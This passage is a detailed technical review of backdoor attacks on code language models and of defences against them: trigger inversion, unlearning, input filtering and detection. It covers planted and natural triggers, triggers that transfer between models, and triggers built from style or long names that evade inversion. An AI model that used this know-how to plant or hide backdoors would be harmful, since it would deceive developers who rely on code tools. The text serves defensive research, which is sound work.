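Here $x_t$ is the share of the token's occurrences that appear with the target word, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these shares over all tokens. If tokens appeared with "file" 5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, a token that appeared with it 31% of the time would have a z-score of 6.5. Chen and colleagues treat any token above 3 as biased.

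CodeBERT's natural trigger for "file" was `align_FN_loads_sam_filename`, in which `filename` has a z-score of 6.50. Its trigger for "data" was `process_Correct_Data_data_csv`, in which `data` has a z-score of 17.77. Every trigger listed for code search and code summarisation contains at least one biased token.

However, biased tokens alone make poor triggers, and the search finds combinations that the counts don't predict. When Chen and colleagues joined the five tokens with the highest z-scores into one trigger, it worked much less well than the trigger from the search and only slightly better than five random tokens.

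The removal test is still the best evidence that the bias matters. Dropping `filename` raised the first trigger's ANR by almost ten points. If the snippets started near the middle of the list, that one token accounted for roughly half of the trigger's effect. Oddly, the test starts from an ANR of 30.99%, while the study's main results give 23.59% for CodeBERT and "file". Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

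This association is less clearly a flaw. Code with a variable called `filename` often does deal with files, and a search engine should take that into account. Chen and colleagues accept that some features are both meaningful and biased, and that the boundary isn't always clear. They count a feature as a natural backdoor when the model relies on it far more than the rest of the code justifies, but they don't say how to measure this. In their example of the hard-coded key, which rose to second place because of the word `filename`, the model does seem to rely on the word too much.

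The explanation fits defect detection less well. Chen and colleagues don't report z-scores for that task, and the one trigger they print, `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, consists mostly of rare pieces. In the detector's training data, `TYPE` appears in 10.49% of the functions and `word` in 1.14%, but `Token` appears in only two functions, `Operation` in seven and `Choice` in none, so the detector can't have learned to associate `Choice` with a label. At least part of this trigger may be closer to a universal adversarial perturbation than to a natural trigger.

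They also tested whether the training setup matters. They changed seven settings of the CodeBERT defect detector one at a time (batch size, input length, number of epochs, learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and learning-rate schedule), retraining it after each change. The earlier natural triggers still succeeded around 40% of the time on every version, close to the original average of 37.65%.

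This shows that ordinary changes to the training don't remove these triggers. The data may not be the cause, because every version also started from the same pre-trained CodeBERT, which could be the source of the weakness. Chen and colleagues tested the retrained models only with the old triggers, so some settings may also have created new ones.

### Triggers that work on several models

Natural triggers often carry over from one model to another. For code search and code summarisation, Chen and colleagues searched for triggers on two of the three architectures together, then tested them on the third, fine-tuned on the same data. They also searched for triggers on models trained on Python and tested them on models of the same architecture trained on Java. The triggers worked in both cases, though usually less well than on the original models, and they kept more of their effect when the models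 shared data. One trigger found on a small model trained to imitate GPT-3.5 also worked on GPT-3.5 itself, with a success rate of 12% in code summarisation.

An attacker with a similar model can use this to find a harmful name without access to the target model. Natural triggers are therefore a security problem even when no one has tampered with the training.

A defender could use the same property to help tell planted triggers from natural ones. A sequence recovered from a suspect model is probably natural if it also works on a clean model trained on similar data, while a planted backdoor is more likely if it works only on the suspect model. The clean model's training data must come from a trustworthy source, because two models trained on the same poisoned collection would share the backdoor. Neither group has tried this test, and some natural triggers would look planted because they lose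 some of their strength when transferred to another model.

### ScanNBT: searching for many triggers

EliBadCode's search settles on one trigger per label and makes small changes to it. If a clean model has many natural triggers, most of them will escape. Chen and colleagues therefore built ScanNBT, which repeats the search and forces each round to look somewhere new. For each target label it works like this:

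1. Start from a random sequence of tokens, leaving out any token on a list of used ones. The list is empty at first.
2. Update the sequence as in EliBadCode's search, and measure the ASR after each update.
3. If the ASR is the highest so far in this round, save the sequence. If it hasn't improved for 10 updates in a row, stop the round.
4. Store the best sequence, add its tokens to the list of used ones, and begin the next round.

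Chen and colleagues tried limits from 5 to 25 and chose 10. With a limit of 5, the rounds ended before the search had explored enough, and limits above 10 took longer without finding better or more varied triggers.

The paper measures variety with Distinct-1, the number of different tokens in a set of triggers divided by the total number of tokens. Two five-token triggers that share four tokens contain six different tokens out of ten, for a score of 0.6. The sets compare as follows for the direction from "defective" to "non-defective" on CodeBERT.

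| Method | Mean ASR | Distinct-1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EliBadCode | 32.46% | 0.21 | 15 min 29 s |
| ScanNBT without restarts | 34.25% | 0.37 | 3 min 52 s |
| ScanNBT | 35.88% | 0.93 | 15 min 23 s |

The jump from 0.21 to 0.93 is largely a result of how the two methods search. EliBadCode's set comes from one run in which each round changes at most one token, so its triggers overlap heavily. ScanNBT forbids tokens from earlier rounds, so its triggers can hardly overlap. The success rates are more informative. Triggers with no tokens in common worked about as well as EliBadCode's and took the same time to find, so this clean detector responds to many unrelated names.

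With a planted backdoor, however, the search might do much worse in the round after it finds `testo`, because it can no longer use those tokens. The drop could be smaller if it finds close substitutes, such as `Test` for `test`. A large drop between rounds could be another sign of a planted trigger, but this remains to be tested because Chen and colleagues ran ScanNBT only on clean models.

The success rates in this comparison are much lower than those in the study's main results, where EliBadCode's trigger for the same direction reached 57.18%. The rates here are averages over all the triggers each method kept, including weaker ones, but averaging can explain at most part of the difference. For EliBadCode the study kept only triggers within 10 points of the best, so if the best had reached 57.18%, the average would be at least 47%. In the opposite direction EliBadCode kept a single trigger,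 and its rate was 9.26%, compared with 18.12% in the main results. The two sets of results must come from different runs or test conditions, which the study doesn't describe. If they come from different runs of the same search, the measured strength of natural triggers can vary by a factor of about two, and a defender would need several runs per model to set a threshold.

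## Unlearning the recovered trigger

Trigger anchoring gives the defender a short token sequence and the label it makes the model predict, but the model still has its backdoor. The last stage, unlearning, can either train the model on programs that contain the trigger, paired with their correct labels, or use gradient ascent to train it away from the attacker's label.

### Correct-label training and gradient ascent

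In correct-label training, every program keeps its own label $y$, whether or not it contains the recovered trigger $\hat t$. The defender minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f_\theta(s),y) + \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f_\theta(s\oplus\hat t),y)$$

A function keeps its correct label, "defective" or "non-defective", when one of its variables is renamed to `testo_init`. The name is therefore not associated with either label, and the model learns to ignore it.

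Gradient ascent uses the recovered target label $\hat y$ and subtracts the second part:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f_\theta(s),y) - \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f_\theta(s\oplus\hat t),\hat y)$$

This loss is the attacker's training loss with one sign changed. Minimising it raises the loss for the target label on triggered programs, so the model gives that label less and less probability. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary code.

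The correct-label loss can't fall below zero, and it gets close to zero once the model answers correctly. Gradient ascent instead maximizes the target-label loss, which grows without limit as that label's probability approaches zero.

With two labels, it is easy to calculate how hard each method pushes. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the target label for a triggered defective function, and let $z$ be the model's raw score for that label before the softmax. The slopes of the two triggered losses are

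$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\left[-\ln(1-p)\right] = p, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z}\left[\ln p\right] = 1-p$$

| Probability of target label | Correct-label loss | Push | Gradient-ascent loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3.91 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.999 |

Training with correct labels changes the model most while the backdoor still works, and stops changing it once the backdoor is gone. Gradient ascent changes the model slowly at first and most after the backdoor has been removed, so the result depends on when the defender stops.

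The methods also differ on non-defective functions that contain the trigger. Correct-label training keeps the model's answer "non-defective", while gradient ascent pushes the model away from that answer. Enough gradient ascent can therefore create a reversed backdoor, in which the trigger name makes the model answer "defective" whatever the code does.

### Conflicting accounts of the labels

It isn't clear which label EliBadCode gives the triggered samples during unlearning. Sun and colleagues write in their introduction that they use the target label. Their method section says "inverted label", which seems to mean the target label that the search recovered, but their experimental setup says "the correct labels".

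Their formula is for gradient ascent, which needs the target label, so it is consistent with the introduction and the method section. The experimental setup, however, describes training on the correct label. They can't have used ordinary training on the target label, with no change of sign, because that would only strengthen the backdoor. Their public code should show which method they used, and the results below also contain some evidence.

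### How much data the repair needs

Unlearning uses far more clean programs than the search, which uses 30 per class. Sun and colleagues unlearn with a tenth of the training set. For defect detection, which has 21,854 training functions, that is about 2,185 correctly labelled functions. Someone who has downloaded a model may find it hard to collect that many, since labelling a function as defective takes expert work. Sun and colleagues don't report how well unlearning works with fewer.

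They insert the trigger into 20% of these samples and leave the rest unchanged. They tried several rates and found that a small share was enough to remove the backdoor, while a large share reduced accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting. One likely reason is that a higher rate leaves fewer unmodified samples, which keep the model accurate on ordinary code.

These settings would give 437 triggered samples, a fifth of 2,185, but they report "about 218 samples" for CodeBERT, which is half as many. They may have used a 10% rate in that test, used half as much clean data, or inserted the trigger only into functions with one of the two labels. The difference matters little in practice, because either number is a tiny fraction of the full training set.

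### Why EliBadCode retrains only the last layer

Training a whole model on a small dataset can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses much of what it learned before. Sun and colleagues therefore update only the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation of a program into a label. They compared this with updating every layer of a backdoored defect detector, and report that updating only the last layer removed the backdoor without harming accuracy.

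If the last layer maps CodeBERT's 768-number representation directly to two labels, it has 1,538 parameters, while the whole model has more than 100 million. Changing its weights can still remove a backdoor. The layer computes each label's score by multiplying each number in the representation by a weight and adding up the results. A trigger shifts the representation, and the backdoor works because the weights turn that shift into a high score for the target label.

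Suppose the representation has only two numbers, and their weights for "non-defective" are 1 and 2. The recovered trigger leaves the first number unchanged and adds 4 to the second, which raises the "non-defective" score by 8. If unlearning changes the second weight to 0, the recovered trigger no longer affects the score, and the model can still use the first number to classify ordinary code.

Unlearning weakens the attacker's own trigger more when that trigger shifts the representation in a similar way to the recovered one. If the attacker's trigger adds 1 and 4, its effect falls from 9 to 1. If it adds 4 and 1, its effect only falls from 6 to 4, and the backdoor largely survives. To remove the backdoor, the recovered trigger therefore has to change the representation in roughly the same way as the attacker's, even if the two names look different.

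This explanation doesn't directly apply to code search, where the model produces vectors for the query and the code and has no layer that assigns labels. Sun and colleagues don't say which parameters they update for that task.

Unlearning the trigger is usually faster than searching for it. On CodeT5, unlearning took about one minute for defect detection and eight minutes for clone detection. For code search, it took about 11 minutes on CodeBERT and UniXcoder, and 30 on CodeT5.

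### Results against CodePoisoner and BadCode

Sun and colleagues also trained the backdoored models on the same amount of clean data without inserting anything, to measure how much of the repair comes from the trigger. The table compares the two methods. Each cell gives the percentages for CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, in that order.

| Task and attack | Before repair | Clean training only | EliBadCode |
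|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodePoisoner (ASR) | 100 / 98.64 / 98.48 | 98.80 / 92.83 / 92.25 | 0.24 / 0.15 / 2.39 |
| Defect detection, BadCode (ASR) | 99.52 / 99.92 / 99.84 | 98.13 / 96.23 / 96.17 | 1.95 / 3.27 / 2.71 |
| Clone detection, CodePoisoner (ASR) | 100 / 100 / 100 | 98.17 / 96.23 / 96.52 | 5.86 / 3.16 / 5.17 |
| Clone detection, BadCode (ASR) | 100 / 100 / 100 | 98.24 / 96.71 / 96.43 | 8.13 / 5.19 / 5.00 |
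| Code search, CodePoisoner (ANR) | 10.04 / 9.50 / 9.11 | 15.15 / 16.17 / 15.22 | 25.12 / 24.76 / 24.98 |
| Code search, BadCode (ANR) | 10.56 / 10.25 / 9.17 | 15.78 / 16.11 / 15.38 | 25.69 / 24.77 / 25.09 |

In the classification tasks, clean training barely weakens the backdoor, so nearly all of the repair comes from the triggered samples. In code search, clean training accounts for a third to just over two-fifths of the improvement in ANR. EliBadCode was less effective against AFRAIDOOR, whose trigger names vary from program to program.

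The control used the same settings as unlearning, so it presumably also updated only the last layer. It shows that this kind of repair needs the recovered trigger, but clean training might still remove these backdoors if it ran longer and updated every layer.

DBS also recovers a trigger and then unlearns it, and its results show that unlearning depends heavily on the search. After DBS treated the CodePoisoner models, the ASR was still 98.13% to 100% in defect detection and 100% in clone detection. Against BadCode, whose trigger `rb` is much shorter, DBS left an ASR of 33% to 61% in defect detection and 50% to 88% in clone detection.

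### What the model learns about the name

The defect-detection rates also help show which functions Sun and colleagues counted when computing the ASR. If they counted every defective function, a model that ignored the trigger would have an ASR equal to its ordinary miss rate, not 0%.

The reported rates suggest that they did count every defective function. Eight of the nine BadCode rates in defect detection, which cover the unrepaired models and those treated with DBS or EliBadCode, correspond to a whole number of functions out of 1,255. For example, 1,254 out of 1,255 is 99.92%, 409 is 32.59% and 41 is 3.27%. The exception is EliBadCode's 1.95% on CodeBERT. A percentage with two decimals would match a whole number by chance only about one time in eight.

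The figure 1,255 is probably the number of defective functions in the test set, because nine different models are unlikely to have all classified the same number of functions as defective. According to Chen and colleagues, the test set has 2,732 functions.

On this count, the repaired CodeBERT model's ASR of 0.24% against CodePoisoner means that it missed only 3 of 1,255 defective functions containing `testo_init`. Without the name, its accuracy is 62.57%, or about 1,023 mistakes. If the model ignored the name, it would also miss about three defective functions without it, and the other 1,020 mistakes would be false alarms on 69% of all sound functions, which is very unlikely. The name probably now makes the model answer "defective".

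Gradient ascent would produce this reversed backdoor. Correct-label training would also produce it if all the triggered samples were defective functions. There would be about 200 of these, close to the unexplained figure of 218. But if Sun and colleagues had inserted the trigger into a random fifth of all samples and kept the correct labels, the model should have learned to ignore the name, and its ASR should have stayed near its miss rate. The description in the experimental setup is therefore the least likely of the three, at least for defect detection.

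A reversed backdoor is useless to an attacker who wants defective code to pass as sound. It may still cause false alarms, especially if the trigger is a short token that also occurs in ordinary names, as `rb` does. The ASR doesn't measure these false alarms, because it includes only changes towards the target label. A defender can check for them by inserting the trigger into sound functions and counting how many the model now flags.

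The same way of counting makes the clone-detection results look better. The repaired clone detectors have F1 scores of 96% to 97%, so they probably miss a few per cent of clones even without a trigger. Much of the remaining 3% to 8% ASR may come from these ordinary mistakes.

### The cost in accuracy

Sun and colleagues state in their abstract that the repair lowers defect detection accuracy by only 0.01% on average, the same as the baseline. But in their results for BadCode, accuracy drops by 1.19 percentage points, from 63.77% to 62.58%.

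The difference probably comes from two mistakes. In the early version of the paper, Sun and colleagues give EliBadCode's average accuracy after the repair as 62.89%, but this is the average for DBS. The drop from 63.77% to 62.89% is 0.0088 as a fraction, which rounds to 0.01, and someone may then have added a percent sign. This would also explain why they report the same drop in accuracy for EliBadCode as for the baseline.

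A drop of 1.19 points matters more in this task than it would in an easier one. If 1,255 of the 2,732 test functions are defective, always answering "non-defective" would give 54% accuracy, and a detector with 64% accuracy is only ten points better.

The fairest comparison is with the models that received only clean training, because it separates the effect of the trigger from that of extra training. Compared with those models, EliBadCode lowers accuracy by an average of 0.93 points for CodePoisoner and 1.52 for BadCode. The BadCode loss is about 15% of the detectors' advantage over always answering "non-defective". On a test set of this size, a one-point loss on a single model could be chance, but accuracy was lower on all six models.

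The other defences were much less useful. ONION, which deletes unlikely tokens from the input, left the ASR at 86% to 90% in defect detection for these two attacks. AttDef, which masks the words that contribute most to the model's answer, cut the ASR of the CodePoisoner model built on CodeT5 to 18.64%, but the model's accuracy fell from 64.06% to 56.37%, barely better than always giving the same answer.

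EliBadCode does not visibly reduce normal performance in the other tasks. In clone detection, the F1 score rises by 1.6 to 3.2 points, but clean training gives nearly the same gain, so the improvement comes from the additional training. In code search, Sun and colleagues measure normal performance with the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the position of the correct result. The MRR was between 0.80 and 0.82 for every model before and after the repair.

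### Unlearning natural triggers

Chen and colleagues applied the same kind of unlearning to unpoisoned models, using the natural triggers that EliBadCode's search had found in them. The table gives their results before and after unlearning, with MRR on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | ASR, defect detection | Accuracy, defect detection | ANR, code search | MRR, code search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 37.7% → 1.9% | 61.3% → 62.6% | 27.2% → 49.3% | 81.6 → 79.1 |
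| CodeT5 | 6.4% → 5.7% | 60.4% → 59.6% | 28.1% → 46.9% | 81.8 → 79.0 |
| UniXcoder | 68.1% → 1.2% | 65.6% → 65.6% | 26.5% → 49.9% | 82.6 → 78.0 |

The reported averages after unlearning are 3.0% for ASR and 48.7% for ANR. In code search, this seems to be a more complete repair than EliBadCode achieved with planted backdoors, where the ANR reached only about 25%.

Chen and colleagues also used an easier test. They measured the repaired models with the triggers that the search had found, so the models had probably recently been trained on the same names or very similar ones. Sun and colleagues tested their repaired models with the attacker's own trigger, which the defender never had.

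The repair also made search worse, lowering the MRR by 2.5 to 4.6 points, whereas repairing planted backdoors hardly changed the MRR. A likely reason is that unlearning words such as `filename` also removes associations that the model needs for ordinary searches. Chen and colleagues describe the change in MRR as limited.

Other defences gave uneven results on natural triggers. Activation clustering groups training samples by their internal representations and discards the smaller group as poisoned. It reduced CodeBERT's ASR in defect detection from 37.7% to 23.6%. DeCE, which changes the training loss so that a model can't fit a trigger too closely, raised the ASR to 47.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that these methods perform poorly because natural triggers don't leave the clear anomalies that poisoning does.

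Unlearning only works on triggers the defender has found. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker who discovers a different natural trigger could use it on the repaired model with nearly its original success rate. They don't measure this, but a defender could test it by using their scanner, ScanNBT, to find ten triggers that share no tokens, then unlearning five and checking whether the other five still work.

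In the two-number example above, unlearning the recovered trigger would weaken other triggers that shift the representation in a similar direction, but not those that shift it in a new one. If most natural triggers shift it in new directions, a defender would have to unlearn them one by one, and in code search each round might further reduce the quality of the results. Experiments on image classifiers give some reason to expect this, because backdoors survived the unlearning of alternative triggers.

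### Whether a removed backdoor can return

Users often train a downloaded model further on their own data. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report doing this with their repaired models, so their results only describe a model immediately after unlearning.

Retraining only the last layer is somewhat concerning because the earlier layers stay as the attacker left them. Chen and colleagues measured a backdoored CodeBERT and found that the planted trigger began to shift the representation substantially at layer 8 of 12. EliBadCode's repair leaves that shift in place and only changes how the last layer responds to it.

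A user who adapts the repaired model to a new task normally replaces the last layer, which discards the whole repair. The backdoor wouldn't necessarily return in its old form, because the new layer has different labels and has not been trained to link the trigger to any of them. But programs with the trigger would still have an unusual representation, so the new layer could assign them almost any label.

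If the user keeps the same task and trains every layer, the representation to which EliBadCode fitted the last layer changes. It is hard to predict whether this would strengthen or weaken the repair. An attacker who could add a few poisoned samples to the new training data would probably find it easier than before to restore the backdoor, since the model already separates triggered programs from ordinary ones.

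A defender can test for this without knowing the attacker's trigger. After each round of further training, they can insert the recovered trigger into clean programs again and check whether the model's answers change. They can also repeat the search, in case a different name now works as a trigger.

### Filtering the input instead of retraining

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and remove the trigger from programs before the model processes them. Sun and colleagues tried this by adding the recovered trigger to ONION and AttDef. The filter compares each input token's vector with those of the recovered trigger's tokens and removes any token whose similarity is above 0.9. In tests on two attacks, this reduced the ASR to 0%.

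This saves retraining time and avoids the need for a tenth of the training data. Because the filter compares vectors rather than spelling, it should also catch close variants, such as `test` when the search finds `Test`.

However, Sun and colleagues don't report how the filter affects accuracy on clean programs, which it could reduce. Python programmers write `"rb"` to open a file for reading in binary mode, so a filter against BadCode's trigger might remove that token from many harmless functions. A recovered trigger such as `Test`, `o` is worse in this respect because the filter checks each token separately and would remove every `o` it found, whereas unlearning trains the model on the two tokens together.

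The filter also has to run on every input. If the user shares the model without the filter, the next user still gets the backdoor.

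## Triggers that a search over names does not recover

The search, the repair and the input filter all assume that the attacker's trigger is a short name. EliBadCode builds each candidate from five tokens that are legal in names and replaces one identifier with it. Attackers can use other kinds of triggers, only some of which overlap with what the search can produce.

| Trigger | Example | Can one five-token name express it? |
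|---|---|---|
| Short fixed name | `testo_init` | Yes |
| Long fixed name | `testo_init_retVal_getFrame` | In part |
| Names that change with the program | AFRAIDOOR's renamed variables | In part |
| Naming style | names that begin with an underscore | In part |
| Dead code | an unused variable, a branch that never runs | Only a name inside it |
| Rewritten constant | `20` written as `(4+6) * 2` | No |
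| Code style | `i = i + 1` where most people write `i++` | No |

### Names longer than the search

Sun and colleagues treated long names as the obvious way for an informed attacker to evade their method. The repair got slightly worse as the names grew from 5 to 10 tokens (see the earlier table of trigger lengths), and the ASR in clone detection reached 9.16%. Sun and colleagues concede that this may be enough for a successful attack, though some of it is probably ordinary error, as in the other clone-detection results. In defect detection, accuracy stayed between 62.74% and 62.97%, so the weaker repairs did no extra harm to normal use.

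Their explanation that recovering part of a long name is enough fits experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which models often responded to part of a trigger. They trained CodeBERT defect detectors on triggers with two parts, a naming style and a way of writing increments, then tested each part alone. With 10% of the training data poisoned, one model had an ASR of 100% for the full trigger, 89.1% for the naming style and 79.8% for the increment. In another model, the ASR was 99.2% for the naming style alone and 50.4% for the increment.

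These results also show that recovering only part of a trigger is risky. If a defender made the first model ignore the naming style, the increment might still activate the backdoor in most programs. This did not happen with the long names. Sun and colleagues tested the repaired models with the whole name, including the tokens that did not fit in a five-token search, and those tokens evidently had little effect. They did not test a trigger that mixes a name with something else, which is a harder case.

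### Names that change from program to program

AFRAIDOOR gives each program its own variable names, so the defender has no single string to find. EliBadCode still removed most of the attack's effect. Each cell gives the percentages for CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, in that order.

| Task | Before repair | After EliBadCode |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection (ASR) | 96.05 / 95.31 / 96.43 | 9.71 / 10.55 / 10.58 |
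| Clone detection (ASR) | 94.76 / 93.12 / 95.28 | 15.11 / 16.20 / 14.08 |
| Code search (ANR) | 11.01 / 10.30 / 9.16 | 25.21 / 24.20 / 25.53 |

After repair, the two attacks with fixed names had an ASR of at most 3.27% in defect detection and 8.13% in clone detection. AFRAIDOOR's ASR was at least roughly three times as high in defect detection and about twice as high in clone detection.

A fixed name can't fully represent such an attack because the defender and the attacker solve different problems. The defender looks for one sequence $t$ that works on average over the clean samples, while the attacker may pick a new one for each program $s$. For any model,

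$$\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\ell(f(s\oplus t),y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\min_{t}\; \ell(f(s\oplus t),y)$$

The left side is the lowest loss that one name can reach, and the right side is the lowest loss with a separate name for each program. Suppose three programs and three candidate names give these (invented) losses for the target label:

| Program | `data` | `buf` | `key` |
|---|---|---|---|
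| A | 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| B | 1.40 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.05 |

The best single name is `key`, with a mean loss of 0.75. With two labels, the model changes a program's label only when the loss is below 0.69, so `key` fools it only on program C. An attacker who uses a different name in each program fools the model on all three, with a mean loss of 0.05. The real gap may be wider, because AFRAIDOOR renames every variable in a program, while EliBadCode's search replaces only one identifier.

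Given this gap, the repair works surprisingly well, probably because the names have something in common. AFRAIDOOR chooses all of them with the same small model and target output, so they may shift the backdoored model's representation in similar directions. Unlearning one name would then weaken the others as triggers. Sun and colleagues don't measure these shifts, so this is a guess.

It is also unclear how much of the remaining ASR comes from the backdoor. In clone detection, the repaired AFRAIDOOR models have F1 scores of 92.6% to 93.5%, against 96% to 97% for models repaired after the other attacks. They probably miss more clones even without the trigger, which would account for some of the remaining ASR of 14% to 16%. In defect detection, none of the six AFRAIDOOR rates corresponds to a whole number of functions out of 1,255, though nearly all the BadCode rates do. Sun and colleagues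 may have used a different set of functions for this attack, but they don't say which.

Code search shows no such gap. All three attacks end at an ANR of about 25%, but if AFRAIDOOR is harder to remove, its ANR should have ended lower. One possible reason it did not is that 25% is close to the value for an unaffected model, but that depends on where the snippets started, which is unclear from the paper.

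A defender could cover more of AFRAIDOOR's trigger names by recovering several and unlearning them together. ScanNBT would supply them because it bans the tokens it has already used, but Chen and colleagues ran it only on clean models.

### Why the gradient does not reach code structure

Triggers made of structure raise a different problem. Take the loop from the earlier example and an equivalent version of it:

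```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    total += a[i];
```

```c
int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    total += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

EliBadCode's gradient estimates the effect of replacing one token while the others stay fixed. Replacing `for` with `while` gives `while (int i = 0; i < n; i++)`, which is not valid C. To reach the `while` version, the search would also have to move the declaration out of the parentheses, move the increment to the end of the loop body and add braces, which changes the program's length. A loss and its gradient can still be computed for the invalid code in between, but the gradient describes the model's reaction to text that is neither version of the loop, and there is no reason to expect the loss to fall steadily along the way.

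A defender could try to add a penalty for invalid programs. If $V(s)$ is 1 when a program compiles and 0 when it doesn't, the search could minimise

$$\ell(f(s),y) + \lambda\,(1 - V(s))$$

This doesn't help a gradient method, because $V$ takes only two values and its slope is zero except where it jumps between them. A parser rejects an invalid program without indicating which small change would bring it closer to valid. A type checker adds dependencies between distant places, since a declaration can determine whether an expression many lines later is legal. Control flow is harder still, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether a branch is dead, meaning that its condition never holds.

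The model never compiles its input, so the defender doesn't need valid programs and could in principle search for a fixed dead-code statement directly, as a sequence of tokens. That search would need more positions, an insertion point between two statements, and the tokens that EliBadCode's name filter removes, such as `=` and `;`. It would be much larger than the unfiltered five-token search, which failed in the one test that Sun and colleagues ran.

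A search over names might still catch some dead code by accident. The poisoned line in the first dead-code example, `int ret_val_ = 1726`, contains an unusual name, and a model could learn to react to `ret_val_` alone. Sun and colleagues tested no dead-code triggers, so it's unknown how often this happens. A rewritten constant can't be caught this way because it contains no name. It also has no single string to recover, because its form depends on the number it replaces.

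### What Ye and colleagues measured

The best evidence on style triggers comes from the December 2025 study by Ye and colleagues. They replaced common ways of writing code with rare ones that behave the same, such as a different loop form. The table gives the ASR on CodeBERT at three poisoning rates.

| Task | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 70.46% | 93.17% | 95.50% |
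| Clone detection | 93.72% | 98.86% | 99.45% |
| Code translation | 78.31% | 96.24% | 97.17% |
| Code repair | 97.65% | 99.68% | 98.68% |

With 10% poisoning, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 92% and 100% on CodeT5 and the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder. Performance on clean programs changed by about one percentage point at most. The attack needs more poisoned data than a name trigger. At 1% poisoning in defect detection, appending a name piece to identifiers gave an ASR of 99.66%, compared with 70.46% for the style trigger. The trigger must also be rare. When 60% of the clean training programs already contained the chosen pattern, the average ASR fell below 50%.

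Ye and colleagues then tried four methods that look for poisoned samples using the model's internal representations. The table gives the share of poisoned samples found, averaged over the four methods.

| Trigger | CodeT5 | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|
| AFRAIDOOR | 66.30% | 58.43% |
| Name piece | 64.40% | 53.82% |
| Dead code | 52.11% | 62.01% |
| Code style | 18.39% | 21.14% |

According to their abstract, the average detection rate for style triggers is "over 25.13% lower" than for inserted ones, but it is unclear whether this means percentage points or a relative reduction. Neither reading matches the table, where the gaps are 33 to 48 percentage points and the relative reductions are 61% to 72%. The body of the paper gives 25.13% as an upper limit on the style trigger's average detection rate on CodeBERT, so the abstract probably misreports this rate as a difference. The results still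 show that style triggers are harder to detect.

On StarCoder, results varied widely between methods, which the averages don't show. Activation clustering found 48.40% of the style samples but also flagged 26.47% of the clean ones. BadActs, a more recent method, flagged 2.40% of the poisoned samples and 4.68% of the clean ones, so a flagged sample was less likely to contain the trigger than one picked at random.

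Rewriting the code was more successful. Ye and colleagues asked ten language models to rewrite 100 poisoned programs for each attack in a standard style, and counted how many triggers this disrupted. On average, it disrupted 63.45% of style triggers and 97.03% of the three inserted kinds together. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did best on style triggers, at 76.67%, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did worst, at 48.17%. Ye and colleagues call the Qwen model the most effective, which contradicts their own figures. They don't report how often the rewritten programs still fooled a backdoored model.

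A fixed style rule can work better, but only if it happens to change the feature that the trigger uses. For one loop-style trigger with 5% poisoning, the ASR was 89.09%. Rewriting that kind of loop in a different form across all programs cut it to 7.15%. A rule about another feature left it at 88.95%, and a rule that happened to require the trigger's own form raised it to 99.23%.

None of these tests involved trigger inversion. Ye and colleagues write that EliBadCode is ineffective against dead code and against style triggers other than naming styles, but they didn't run it on these triggers. They infer this from the search space, which contains only names. The inference is strong for trigger recovery, because no sequence of name tokens can turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop. It is less certain what EliBadCode would report for such a model. If no name gives a low loss for either label,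 the method would declare the model clean. If the search finds a strong natural trigger, the method might flag the model for the wrong reason, and unlearning that name would probably leave the style trigger working.

### Searching without a gradient

To find style triggers, a defender could search over coding styles instead of names. Ye and colleagues list 25 style patterns of 9 types for C, C++ and Java, and provide a tool that rewrites programs from one pattern to another. The list is short enough to search without a gradient. The defender can rewrite each clean sample into each pattern and measure how often the model's answer changes, which takes 1,500 runs of the model for 60 samples. Testing all 300 pairs of patterns adds 18,000 runs, still less than a twentieth of the roughly 384,000 that EliBadCode's name search needs.

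This test would be practical, but Ye and colleagues did not try it, and it has limits. The defender needs samples that contain each feature, since a program without a loop can't carry a loop-style trigger. The defender also needs to know how often the same rewriting changes a clean model's answers. Ye and colleagues don't provide this, since their tables show only a dash or 0.00% for clean models, apparently as placeholders. The biggest limit is that the test can find only the patterns somebody thought to list. Ye and colleagues point out that their 25 patterns are a small part of what an attacker could use, and mention rarely used language features and textbook constructions that seldom occur in production code.

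### Inverting whole instructions in binary code

*PELICAN* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) shows how a gradient search can handle units larger than names in compiled programs. It attacks models that read assembly code, the readable form of machine instructions, and predict properties such as a function's name or the types of its parameters. Nobody has poisoned these models, so the attack looks for natural triggers. Its first half is a trigger inversion that a defender could also use.

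In one example, a search over single tokens returned a row of repeated `MOV` tokens, brackets and register names that changed the model's output on over 90% of functions but didn't form a valid instruction. Zhang and colleagues therefore restricted the search to a dictionary of 119,640 valid instructions from a standard collection of benchmark programs. An instruction has at most 17 tokens, so each dictionary entry is a block of 17 embeddings. The search adjusts a weighted mixture of these blocks by gradient descent, as PICCOLO does with whole words. Since the weights don't always settle on one entry, the method keeps the five instructions with the largest weights as candidates.

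The second half keeps the program's behavior unchanged. Zhang and colleagues take a short sequence of instructions without jumps, execute it several times from random starting values, and record how the registers and memory change. A constraint solver then looks for a new sequence that makes the same changes, touches no other memory and contains a trigger instruction. Several executions are necessary because a single one can match the wrong instruction. If a register goes from 6 to 12, the instruction might double the value or set it to 12. A second execution in which it goes from 37 to 74 rules out the latter. A symbolic check then tests whether the old and new sequences are equivalent for all inputs. If they are not, the method tries another part of the function.

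The table gives the average ASR over 15 models for five analysis tasks.

| Instructions in the trigger | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63.87% |
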